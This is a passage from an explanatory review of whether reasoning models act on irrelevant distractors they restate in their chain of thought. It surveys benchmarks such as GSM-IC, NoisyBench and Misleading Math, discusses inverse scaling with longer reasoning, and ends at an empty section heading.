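# Do reasoning models act on distractors they repeat in their chain of thought?

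## What the claim says and what would show it

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models tend to beat ordinary language models at mathematics, logic and programming.

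A reasoning model often begins its chain of thought by copying or paraphrasing the question, and the copy can include parts of the prompt that are irrelevant to the answer. This repetition may be harmless, or it might make the model more likely to act on the irrelevant parts, because the model's own text feeds back into it and those parts then appear in both the prompt and the trace.

### How a model writes a trace

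A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats, often for thousands of tokens, until the program draws a token that marks the end. At every step, the model's only input is the text so far.

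As a formula, the probability of a whole output $y$ of $m$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens the model has already written. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, use the logarithm of these same probabilities to compare a trace that opens by repeating the question with a copy from which they have cut the repetition.

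The part to the right of the bar is what matters for distractors. When the model reaches the first token of its answer, its input is the prompt plus the entire trace. *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?* (2025) explains that output tokens count the same as input tokens. A model that writes more therefore in effect lengthens its own prompt. However, markers show where the user's text ends and the model's begins, and training could in principle teach a model to weigh the two differently.

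The trace is ordinary text. According to the explainer *what is reasoning*, gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly released model, uses special tokens to mark which text is reasoning and which is the answer, and a parser separates the two into different streams. With closed models, users probably see a summary instead of the raw trace. This makes it harder to count how often a model repeats a phrase, because the summary may drop repetitions or add its own.

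### Two fruits and a 61% probability

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wrote very easy counting questions and added irrelevant material to them. In one, the user has an apple and an orange of unknown variety. The prompt then adds a friend's riddle, in which there is a 61% probability that the fruits are "exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange", and ends with "Calculate how many fruits you have." The answer is 2, whatever the variety.

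The other prompts in the set have the same structure. Each starts with two objects, continues with one to five distracting snippets, and ends with a question about the objects. The correct answer is always 2. The snippets are numerical statements in half of the 5,000 prompts and Python code in the other half. Because the counting never gets harder, any change in accuracy as the number of snippets increases is due to the snippets.

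What might a model write in reply? The following three traces are invented. This one ignores the riddle:

> There is one apple and one orange. One plus one is 2.

This invented trace repeats the riddle and dismisses it:

> There is an apple and an orange. There is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. That is about the variety, not the number. So the answer is 2.

And this one, also invented, repeats the riddle and uses it:

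> There is an apple and an orange. There is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. So the expected number of fruits is 0.61 × 2 = 1.22, which rounds to 1.

The dismissing trace and the using trace are identical for two sentences, and the copy of the riddle is accurate in both. The mistake comes with the multiplication. You can't tell from the trace whether the copied sentence made the multiplication more likely.

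Gema and colleagues print two real responses by Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, to a similar question about a board game and a video game. The prompt mentions a 13% probability that the games are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them. With reasoning switched off, the model listed both percentages and correctly answered 2. With a large reasoning budget, it reached 2 twice but kept returning to the percentages, then multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. The correct response shows that a model can mention a number without using it to get its answer, though two responses are too few to show how often either outcome occurs.

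### Terms

A *distractor* is material in the prompt that has no bearing on the correct answer but may look relevant. The 61% is a distractor because it is irrelevant to the number of fruits but looks like a number to use, since the prompt says "calculate".

A *misleading cue* points to a particular wrong answer. The multiple-choice prompts in *Thought Branches* (2025) contain remarks such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. In the fruit riddle, a cue would be a friend insisting that there are three. Experimenters like cues because they know in advance which wrong answer to look for and can measure how often the model gives it, a rate called *uptake*. The 61% doesn't point to a particular answer, so a model misled by it could answer 1, 61 or 1.22. A cue also contains a claim about the answer, so a model that repeats it has more or less written down a conclusion, which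 is not true of a model that repeats the riddle. Findings about cues may therefore not carry over to distractors.

A *restatement* is a passage of the trace that repeats or paraphrases part of the prompt without yet drawing a conclusion from it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of traces into eight types, including restatements, which add nothing new, reasoning steps, which derive new content, and conclusions, which assert an answer. Its restatement category also includes repeats of the trace's own earlier steps. A sentence is split in two when its clauses serve different functions, so "there is a 61% probability, so I should multiply" would count as a restatement followed by another type of step. Pairs of human annotators agreed closely on the labels for 31 traces, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, they disagreed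 most often over whether a step was reasoning or one of the other types, which matters here because the copying question depends on distinguishing restatement from reasoning.

*Reliance* means that the answer would differ if the distractor were absent, so testing for it requires running the model without the distractor. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for questions of practical judgment in *DRIFTLENS*. They run a question alone, run it again with an irrelevant fact about the user in front (age, occupation, disability), and compare the steps of the two traces. They also run it with meaningless prefixes, such as filler words and blank space, because almost any change to a prompt may shift the output a little. Only a shift larger than that background level is evidence that the user fact had an effect.

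Because the model samples tokens at random, reliance is also a question of how often it answers wrongly with and without the riddle. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 2, in 99 of 100 runs without the riddle and in 80 of 100 runs with it. Then the riddle accounts for about 19 of the 20 wrong answers, though a reader may not be able to tell from the traces which one would have been wrong anyway.

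*Self-priming* is the unconfirmed hypothesis that restating a distractor makes a model more likely to act on it. The term comes from psychology, where priming means that exposure to one thing influences the response to a later one. For example, people may recognize the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". Only the term is borrowed, and nothing about human minds is evidence for or against the hypothesis. Researchers already use "priming" in other senses for language models. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) covers the tendency of models to reuse words and sentence structures from earlier in a text, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses "factual priming" for the idea that writing down related facts helps a model recall a fact.

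Two other effects are easy to confuse with self-priming. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the context. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes "contextual drag", the effect of a wrong draft on a new attempt at the same problem. In both cases the harmful text is wrong, but a restated distractor can be an accurate quotation, so even strong evidence for either effect would not establish self-priming.

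### The argument in five premises

Showing that models act on distractors because they repeat them takes more than showing that they repeat them. The full argument needs five premises, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

1. Distractors in the prompt change answers. To test this, an experimenter runs the same questions with and without distractors and compares the accuracy, which is the kind of comparison behind *Lost in the Noise* (2026).
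2. Models copy distractors into their traces, and copying goes with error. The test is to measure how much of each trace also occurs word for word in the irrelevant part of the prompt, and then to compare traces that end in right and wrong answers, as Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, do.
3. The trace carries influence beyond what the prompt exerts directly. A *transplant* tests this: the experimenter moves part of a trace that the model wrote with a cue into a prompt without the cue, and lets the model continue.
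4. Longer reasoning adds to that influence. Here the experimenter varies the length of the reasoning on the same questions, or samples several traces per question and ranks them by length, and looks at how accuracy changes.
5. The restatement itself does this, and not only a conclusion drawn from it. The test is a *thought injection*, in which the experimenter inserts text that the model did not write into its trace and lets it continue, as in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), but with a bare restatement as the inserted text.

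The second premise is the easiest to overrate, because copying and error could be correlated without any self-priming. Some distractors look more relevant than others, and a model may both copy and use those more often even if copying them has no effect on its answer. A model that is already going to multiply by 0.61 will also probably write down the 61% first, so copying can come before the error without causing it.

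The third premise separates two ways the riddle could affect the model's answer to the fruit question. The riddle is still in the prompt when the model answers, so it could mislead the model directly, even if the model had written no trace. It could also act through what the model wrote about it in the trace. A transplant rules out the direct route because the new prompt contains no cue. But the transplanted text may contain a half-finished argument as well as a restatement, so a successful transplant doesn't settle the fifth premise. The design of *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) has the same limitation. It takes two versions of a supporting text with different answers and pairs each version with the trace the model wrote from the other. This produces a *stale trace*, whose conclusion contradicts the evidence the model has when it answers. If the answer follows a stale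 trace, the most obvious explanation is the trace's conclusion.

The fourth premise concerns the length of reasoning. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while answering, measured here in reasoning tokens. *Inverse scaling* means that performance falls as some resource grows, whether that is reasoning length or model size. *Overthinking* is reasoning beyond what a question needs, which uses extra tokens and sometimes lowers accuracy. Length is hard to interpret as evidence because a longer trace has room for more restatements of the riddle, but also for more doubts and more attempts to find a use for the 61%. If the model sets its own length, the long traces may be the ones where it was already struggling. Telling the model to think for longer avoids that problem but creates another, because the model may take the instruction as a sign that counting two fruits is harder than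 it looks.

That leaves the fifth premise, which is the distinctive part of the self-priming hypothesis. A clean test would keep the riddle in the prompt throughout. In one condition the trace begins with a sentence that repeats the riddle; in the other it begins with a harmless sentence of the same length. The model continues each of them many times, and the experimenter compares the error rates:

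$$\Delta = p(\text{wrong} \mid x_d, s_d) - p(\text{wrong} \mid x_d, s_0)$$

Here $x_d$ is the prompt with the distractor, $s_d$ the restatement and $s_0$ the harmless sentence. Self-priming predicts that $\Delta$ is greater than zero. If $\Delta$ is zero, the restatement makes no difference. $\Delta$ could even be negative, because a model that has written down the distractor can then dismiss it, as in the invented trace above, and Hao and colleagues propose that repeating the question refocuses a model's attention on the problem. A sentence in the experimenter's wording may not affect the model as its own sentence would, so it would be better to take the restatement from a trace the model wrote and cut that trace off before the first inference.

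The sign of $\Delta$ matters for deciding whether to train a model to stop repeating distractors. If distractors in the prompt cause errors directly, or only once the model has drawn a bad conclusion from them, this training would shorten the model's traces without making its answers more accurate.

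## How much distractors in the prompt lower accuracy

Before reasoning models existed, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of distractors in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They made many versions of each of 100 school arithmetic problems by adding a different irrelevant sentence to each version, for example about somebody's shoe size, and named the resulting dataset GSM-IC. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted with one worked example, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every version of only 6% of the problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%).

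*Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic among the benchmarks that followed. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic problems to control the distractors exactly, and found that distractors impaired both the choice of steps and the arithmetic. However, text that is merely irrelevant no longer lowers every model's accuracy, even among small models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to a four-step deduction. With 128 irrelevant rules, the reasoning models phi-4-reasoning-plus and gpt-oss:20b still got every answer right, as did the ordinary models gemma3:27b and mistral-small3.2:24b. The reasoning model deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% accuracy with 64 rules.

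### NoisyBench and the 80% fall

Accuracy falls much more on NoisyBench, the benchmark that *Lost in the Noise* introduced in January 2026. Its 2,766 questions come from 11 existing datasets. Three datasets contain questions about retrieved documents, three contain reasoning problems, three test for social bias and attitudes such as a survival instinct, and two contain customer service tasks that require tools.

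Each question appears in four conditions: alone, with random documents, with random chat histories, and with a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. The document datasets already had hard negatives. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the others, and a filtering step discarded any that altered the question or gave away the answer. The average scores of the seven models were:

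| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives | Fall with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40.5% |
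| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 80.6% |

The headline figure, a fall of "up to 80%", is the last one in the table. It depends heavily on the type of average. *Lost in the Noise* uses the harmonic mean, which for $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}$$

A score close to zero has a very large reciprocal, so a single one can drag the whole average down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has such a score. On TauBench Retail, one of the customer service datasets, it falls from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the other ten reciprocals add up to 0.493. The two averages are therefore

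$$\frac{11}{0.339} \approx 32.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{11}{1.743} \approx 6.3$$

Without TauBench Retail they become

$$\frac{10}{0.241} \approx 41.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10}{0.493} \approx 20.3$$

This is a fall of about 51%. An ordinary mean over all 11 datasets falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%. The same dataset also inflates the model's fall when the distractors are random documents, which is 64% with that dataset and about 33% without it. Gemini-2.5-Pro has no score near zero, but its fall is also smaller with an ordinary mean, at 29% instead of 38%. So the distractors lower these models' accuracy a lot, though 80% is a poor summary of the drop.

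The scores also differ from plain accuracy. For nine of the datasets, the score estimates how often at least one of $k$ attempts is right, with $k$ usually set to 8 if the original dataset has no rule for it. A drop in this score means the model gets more questions wrong in all $k$ attempts. For the customer service datasets, a task counts as solved only if all $k$ attempts succeed, which pushes low scores even closer to zero.

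Accuracy falls much more on some datasets than on others, which the averages don't show. With hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro falls from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, where it has to combine facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME25, a competition mathematics test. DeepSeek-R1-0528 falls from 76.0 to 41.4 on AIME25. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Gemini-2.5-Pro falls from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 from 93.0 to 33.7. *Lost in the Noise* attributes these two falls on BBQ to random distractors, but its results table lists them under hard negatives and gives scores of 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents.

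### Competing examples and mere extra items

Why would a text that resembles the question do more harm than a random one? One possibility is that it offers the model something to use. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark, CogLoadBench, that helps to test this. Each prompt contains one target problem among a number of other problems, and repeats the target question at the end with an instruction to answer only that one. There are three kinds of problem:

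- In the math problems, the model keeps track of a quantity, such as how many scones Julia has left.
- In the context problems, it follows a chain of five changes, such as one sediment turning into another, back to the start.
- In the analogy problems, it sees pairs of short codes, works out the rule that turns one code into the other (put an exclamation mark in front, for instance), and applies the rule to a new code.

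Gupta and colleagues ran five ordinary instruction-tuned models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B. The average accuracy, in percent, depended on how many other problems were in the prompt:

| Kind of problem | Target alone | 4 others | 9 others | 19 others | 49 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 89.3 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 75.3 |
| Context | 93.3 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 90.8 | 78.6 |
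| Analogy | 75.5 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 38.3 | not run |

Adding nineteen math problems to the prompt lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while adding four analogies lowered it by 24. The model only has to skip the extra math problems, but the extra analogies contain examples of other rules, which it may apply to the target.

More problems also make the prompt longer, so the table alone can't separate the effect of competition from that of length. A second comparison keeps the number of extra problems fixed and changes how much they resemble the target. Greater resemblance lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 79.7% in math and from 52.3% to 21.0% in the analogies. In the context problems it raised accuracy slightly, from 93.8% to 97.8%, probably because the question names an entity that occurs only in the target chain. So resemblance seems to lower accuracy only when it makes it unclear which material to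 use.

The analogy result needs some caution, because the prompt doesn't mark which examples belong to the target. When the other examples are about a different subject, the model can use that to tell them apart. In the high-resemblance condition, they share the target's subject but follow a different rule, which makes the correct rule nearly ambiguous. Guessing among the three possible rules would give about 33%, so a score of 21% suggests that the models often applied the rule most of the examples follow. These examples are closer to misleading cues than to distractors such as the 61% in the fruit riddle, because they point to a particular wrong answer.

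Stronger models show a similar pattern on real documents. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage from a legal contract and asked for the words that answer a question about it. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct words. When they added 49 random passages from other contracts, GPT-5 fell from 68.5 to 40.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 78.0 to 53.6. With 49 passages chosen for their similarity to the target, GPT-5 scored 29.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.5. Four similar passages lowered GPT-5's score to 50.1, and four random ones lowered it to 61.1.

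### The first few misleading documents

When a search tool fills a prompt with documents, they are usually a mixture of useless and misleading ones. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how accuracy depends on the proportions of the two. Each of their prompts has one passage with the answer and is filled to a fixed length with other text, so only the mixture changes. Some of this text is Wikipedia passages on the topic of the question that don't contain the answer. The rest is either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler text about green grass and blue sky.

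In prompts of 128,000 tokens with filler, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.0% of one set of questions correctly when there were no related passages. Accuracy was 72.5% when they made up 10% of the distracting material and 62.0% when they made up all of it. The first tenth therefore caused

$$\frac{87.0 - 72.5}{87.0 - 62.0} = 0.58$$

of the total fall, where a steady decline would give 0.1. (The text of *The First Drop of Ink* gives 0.58 as the figure for Qwen2.5-7B, but according to its tables that model's figure is 0.63.) The largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from 91.5% to 84.5% to 77.5%, so half of its smaller fall came with the first tenth.

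Gao and colleagues explain this with attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so whatever goes to one passage is missing elsewhere. If a share $p$ of the distracting text is related to the question, the weight on the passage with the answer is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the weight that the distracting text would receive if it were all filler, $b$ is the weight it would receive if it were all related passages, and $c$ is the weight of the rest of the prompt, each relative to the weight of the passage with the answer. Gao and colleagues measured these weights in the small part of Llama-3.1-8B that retrieves facts from the prompt, and found that $b$ was about 340 times $a$. At $p = 0.1$, in units of $a$, the related passages therefore contribute $0.1 \times 340 = 34$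 and the filler contributes 0.9. The related passages are a tenth of the distracting text but receive about 97% of its weight, and most of the loss in accuracy has already occurred.

The formula predicts the shape of the curve well, but attention is probably not the whole explanation. Sharpening the model's attention should favor the passage with the answer, but accuracy fell when Gao and colleagues tried it. They suspect this is because the model was never trained with that setting. The effect is also specific to long prompts. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% with no related passages, 89.5% when they made up a tenth of the filler, and 82.5% when they made up all of it.

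### Length and newer models

Long prompts lower accuracy partly because of their length itself. Gao and colleagues started with prompts of about 131,000 tokens and removed either related or random passages. As the prompts shrank to about 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whichever kind they removed. Removing related passages helped more than removing random ones only once almost no related passages were left.

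Prompt length matters less in *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems whose prompts are probably far shorter. Qwen3-32B had the largest fall in accuracy when 20 distracting rules were added. It solved 76.74% of the problems without those rules, and 75.69% in a control that had longer prompts but no distracting rules. Length therefore explains about one point of the fall, and the content of the rules explains the rest.

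*QMFOL* also tests the newest models in these experiments. Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode lost less accuracy to the 20 rules than the other models did. This is consistent with stronger models being harder to distract, but performance on clean problems doesn't reliably predict robustness. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned better than DeepSeek-V3.2 but was less robust. In NoisyBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best average without distractors but lost a larger share of it to hard negatives than gpt-oss-120b did.

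A small average fall in accuracy can also hide larger changes in individual answers, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines. If distractors turn ten right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, the number of right answers falls by only two, although 18 answers have changed. *QMFOL* suggests that distractors sometimes help, perhaps by prompting more careful reasoning.

How an experimenter presents distractors can also affect accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, found that irrelevant documents cut the model's score on factual questions by 30–40% before any training to prevent this. The prompt began with four solved examples whose documents supported their answers, so the model had seen only useful documents before it received a question with irrelevant ones.

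### What a change of prompt leaves open

These comparisons support the first premise, but they vary only the prompt, so they can't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes through the trace. *Lost in the Noise* proposes that when a model uses tools, half-formed conclusions drawn from distractors feed into its later steps. Its evidence is that tools raised scores without distractors and lowered them with distractors, but this would also happen if the tools brought in more bad material.

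Distractors can mislead a model even when it doesn't write a long chain of thought. In CogLoadBench, competing examples misled the five models, which wrote only a brief explanation before each answer.

Shi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that repeating a distractor can be harmful, on the basis of one example. Maria buys soap at 8 dollars a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend in a year. The answer is 48 dollars. An added, irrelevant sentence is about a neighbor who buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. The model copied out the whole problem, including the sentence about the neighbor, then multiplied 8 by 12 and answered 96. It never used the number 10, and Shi and colleagues concluded that having the irrelevant sentence in the reasoning was enough to cause the error. But the sentence was also in the prompt, and they compared this run only with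 one where it was in neither place. To separate the effect of repeating the sentence from the effect of reading it, they would have needed a third run, with the sentence in the prompt but not in the copy.

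## Whether longer reasoning makes distraction worse

Longer reasoning could make distraction worse by giving a model more chances to repeat a distractor, or reduce it by giving the model more chances to identify the distractor as irrelevant. Experiments have found both effects.

### Wasted reasoning and lost answers

Research on overthinking has mostly treated it as inefficiency, where models write far more than an easy question needs but still get it right. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this "verbose" overthinking and distinguish it from "harmful" overthinking, in which a model reaches the correct answer, keeps going, and ends with a wrong one.

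To find where a trace first reaches the correct answer, they cut it at every line break. After each cut they added a sentence in which the model suddenly has the answer, which forces it to answer from the trace so far. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer after the first $i$ steps, $N$ is the number of steps and $y$ is the correct answer, harmful overthinking means that

$$\hat{y}_i = y \ \text{ for some } i < N, \quad \text{but} \quad \hat{y}_N \neq y$$

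R1-VL, a model that reasons about images, lost a correct answer in this way on 7.8% of the questions in a set about diagrams and on 23.3% of those in MathVision, a harder set of math problems with pictures.

Some of these "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random among four options, independently at each of ten cuts, has a $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%, chance of being right at least once. Real answers at neighboring cuts resemble each other, so luck inflates the rate of lost answers much less than this. Caldarella and colleagues point out that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet the rate was 11% on those and 24% on free-form questions. That argument is reasonable, although the free-form questions may also have been harder.

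None of these questions had added distractors, so models sometimes reach a correct answer and then reason themselves out of it even without irrelevant text. To attribute harmful overthinking to distractors, an experimenter has to add them to the prompt and then vary the length of the reasoning.

### Two ways to vary the length

Gema and colleagues did this with their counting questions, in two different designs.

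In the controlled design, the researchers asked for a particular length of reasoning. In the system prompt, they set a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, added a phrase such as "think harder", and told the model in capital letters to use the whole budget. OpenAI's models got one of three built-in settings (low, medium or high) instead of a number. For a budget of zero, the researchers switched off Claude's thinking mode and gave DeepSeek R1 an empty reasoning section. Each model answered every question three times at each budget. The graphs plot average accuracy at each budget against the average number of tokens the model wrote. Models don't follow these budgets closely, but they wrote more when the budget was larger.

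In the natural design, the prompt asked the model to think step by step and didn't mention a budget. The model answered each question five times. Gema and colleagues then ranked each question's five responses by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Each rank includes one response to every question, so hard questions can't be overrepresented among the longer responses.

### Results on the counting questions

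The set with numerical distractors is called Misleading Math, and the set with code is called Misleading Python. As reasoning got longer, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Math, controlled | Math, natural | Python, controlled | Python, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% to 85–90% | Near 100% to 85–90% | Near 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | 70% to 30% with five distractors | No clear trend | No clear trend |
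| OpenAI o3 | Stable | Slight fall | Rise | Rise with one distractor, mixed with more |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate on both sets in the controlled design. On Misleading Math, Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell even with a single distractor, while Sonnet 4's and Opus 4's fell only with several.

OpenAI's o3 stayed above 95% on Misleading Math, which may be partly because it wrote shorter traces than Opus 4 and R1. On Misleading Python, o3 improved with longer reasoning but still scored lower than Opus 4 did after Opus 4's score had fallen.

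Two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, showed opposite trends in the two designs. They did better on Misleading Math when they went from no reasoning to a short trace, and then leveled off. In the natural design, however, their longer responses were less accurate than their shorter ones.

Gema and colleagues also read the traces and found that, in a typical failure, the model starts with the distractors, moves on to the simple answer, and then returns to the distractors. In the board-game trace described earlier, Opus 4 reached the answer 2 and then wrote that the precise percentages "might be hinting at something more complex than just 2 games". It later defended 26 partly because 26 is even and less than 38, which matched two other remarks in the prompt. So a long trace contains attempts to find a use for the distractor and reasons for thinking it must have one, as well as repetitions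 of it.

The experimenters describe this as a tendency to use every piece of information in the prompt. The tendency often helps, because most school problems include only the numbers needed to solve them.

### Familiar riddles and predicted grades

A variant of Misleading Math imitates famous paradoxes. One question states that in a room of $n$ people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Opus 4 and R1 again became less accurate as their budgets grew. Their traces typically begin with a statement that the problem resembles the Birthday Paradox, followed by an attempt at the complicated solution that the real paradox needs.

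In the controlled design, adding more distractors to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so the model paid attention to the question instead. They couldn't read o3's traces, so for o3 this explanation rests on accuracy alone. Still, the result counts against any simple version of self-priming in which each additional distracting sentence lowers accuracy further.

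In another task, which uses real data, the model predicts a student's grade from 0 to 10 based on habits such as hours of study, sleep and exercise. Study hours correlate most strongly with the actual grades (0.73), and several of the other facts have little or no connection to them. As Opus 4's budget grew, its predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely. Prediction error rose for Opus 4, Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini but fell for Qwen3-32B. In the natural design, most models showed no clear trend.

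One student studied 6.2 hours a day, reportedly exercised for 9 hours, and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384. Both reasoning traces go through all seven facts about the student and call 9 hours of exercise extremely high. They differ mainly in how much the model lowers its predicted grade because of the exercise. Since the short trace also restates every fact, omission can't explain its smaller error in this case.

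Gema and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding 8 or 16 example students with their grades to the prompt. With these examples, longer reasoning stopped increasing the error, except in o3-mini. The prompt still contained the irrelevant facts, now for many more students, but the model could look for the most similar student and start from that grade. In one published trace with these examples, the model still discusses sleep, stress and exercise at length, and predicts 8.9 for a student whose grade was 8.98. A model can apparently write a lot about weak evidence without much harm if it also has better evidence.

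But the examples have to be good. In a further test, the examples came from a group of students whose grades were at a different level for the same study hours. The predictions were far off, and longer reasoning didn't make them better or worse.

### Distractors that did little harm at any length

Using the same controlled design, Gema and colleagues found no inverse scaling on GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. They chose its most difficult distractors, which share the problem's topic, use overlapping names and contain plausible numbers. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 each kept about the same accuracy at every reasoning length, both on GSM-IC and on three arithmetic sets without distractors.

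There are two possible reasons for the difference from Misleading Math. GSM-IC distractors are plain facts, such as someone's shoe size, while Misleading Math distractors look like puzzles that are harder than the question itself. The GSM-IC traces were also shorter, at under 1,000 tokens, so the models may not have reasoned long enough to be distracted.

Gema and colleagues also added text from unrelated fields (philosophy, cognitive biases and the alignment of language models) to the counting questions. Accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. One snippet included a misleading cue, the claim that 90% of models agree with the user's preference for a total of 4, but it had almost no effect. Distractors seem to reduce accuracy most when they look like inputs to the calculation.

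### Confusion could cause both length and error

An objection to these results is that a model confused by a question may write more and also be more likely to get it wrong. Long traces would then be less accurate even if their length did no harm.

A made-up example shows how much this matters in the natural design. Suppose a model gets confused in 10% of its runs, whatever its budget. Confused runs are always wrong and always longer than the others, and all other runs are right. Length has no effect at all on accuracy here. When the experimenter ranks five responses by length, the longest one is right only if none of the five is confused:

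$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The shortest response is wrong only if all five are confused, which has a probability of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. The graph would therefore show accuracy falling from almost 100% to 59% as responses get longer. Ranking the responses within each question removes the effect of hard questions, but not the effect of bad runs.

In the controlled design, the same model would score 90% at every budget. The experimenter chose the budget before any run started, and each point on the graph averages all the runs at one budget, confused or not, so confused runs can't be concentrated at the larger budgets. The objection would apply to a comparison of long and short responses within a single budget, which these graphs don't make.

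In the controlled design, asking Opus 4 to reason for longer lowered its accuracy, so confusion that is independent of the budget can't explain the fall. If the longer traces led to more confusion, that would be one way longer reasoning does harm rather than an alternative explanation.

It is unclear whether the length or the instruction was responsible. The instruction may make the question look hard, and a model that obeys it has to fill the space with something. Gema and colleagues partly addressed this with a third design, in which the model is given a budget but told it needn't use all of it. All three Claude models still became less accurate on Misleading Math. Opus 4 also became less accurate in the natural design, which sets no budget and has different weaknesses.

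DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most dramatic result in the experiment, but it is the weakest evidence about cause and effect. It appears only in the natural design, where confusion alone could easily produce it. If half of a model's runs were confused, the calculation above would give 97% for the shortest responses and 3% for the longest, a much steeper fall than R1's. R1 showed no clear trend when the experimenters requested longer reasoning. Length could still harm R1, since the budgets changed its actual length only loosely.

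The same study also tested logic puzzles in which the model uses dozens of clues to work out who is standing in which position. In the natural design, all nine models did worse in their longer responses. Yet two of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, did better on the same puzzles when the prompt asked for more reasoning. The natural design can therefore show a decline even where extra reasoning helps.

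*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found a similar gap between the two kinds of variation when it measured how inconsistent a model's errors are from run to run. Larger reasoning budgets made errors somewhat more consistent, but errors were less consistent when models naturally reasoned for longer, and this second effect was larger. The same caution applies to the common finding that wrong answers come with longer traces, which appears in both *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). One would expect this finding whether or not length did harm.

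### Longer reasoning without distractors

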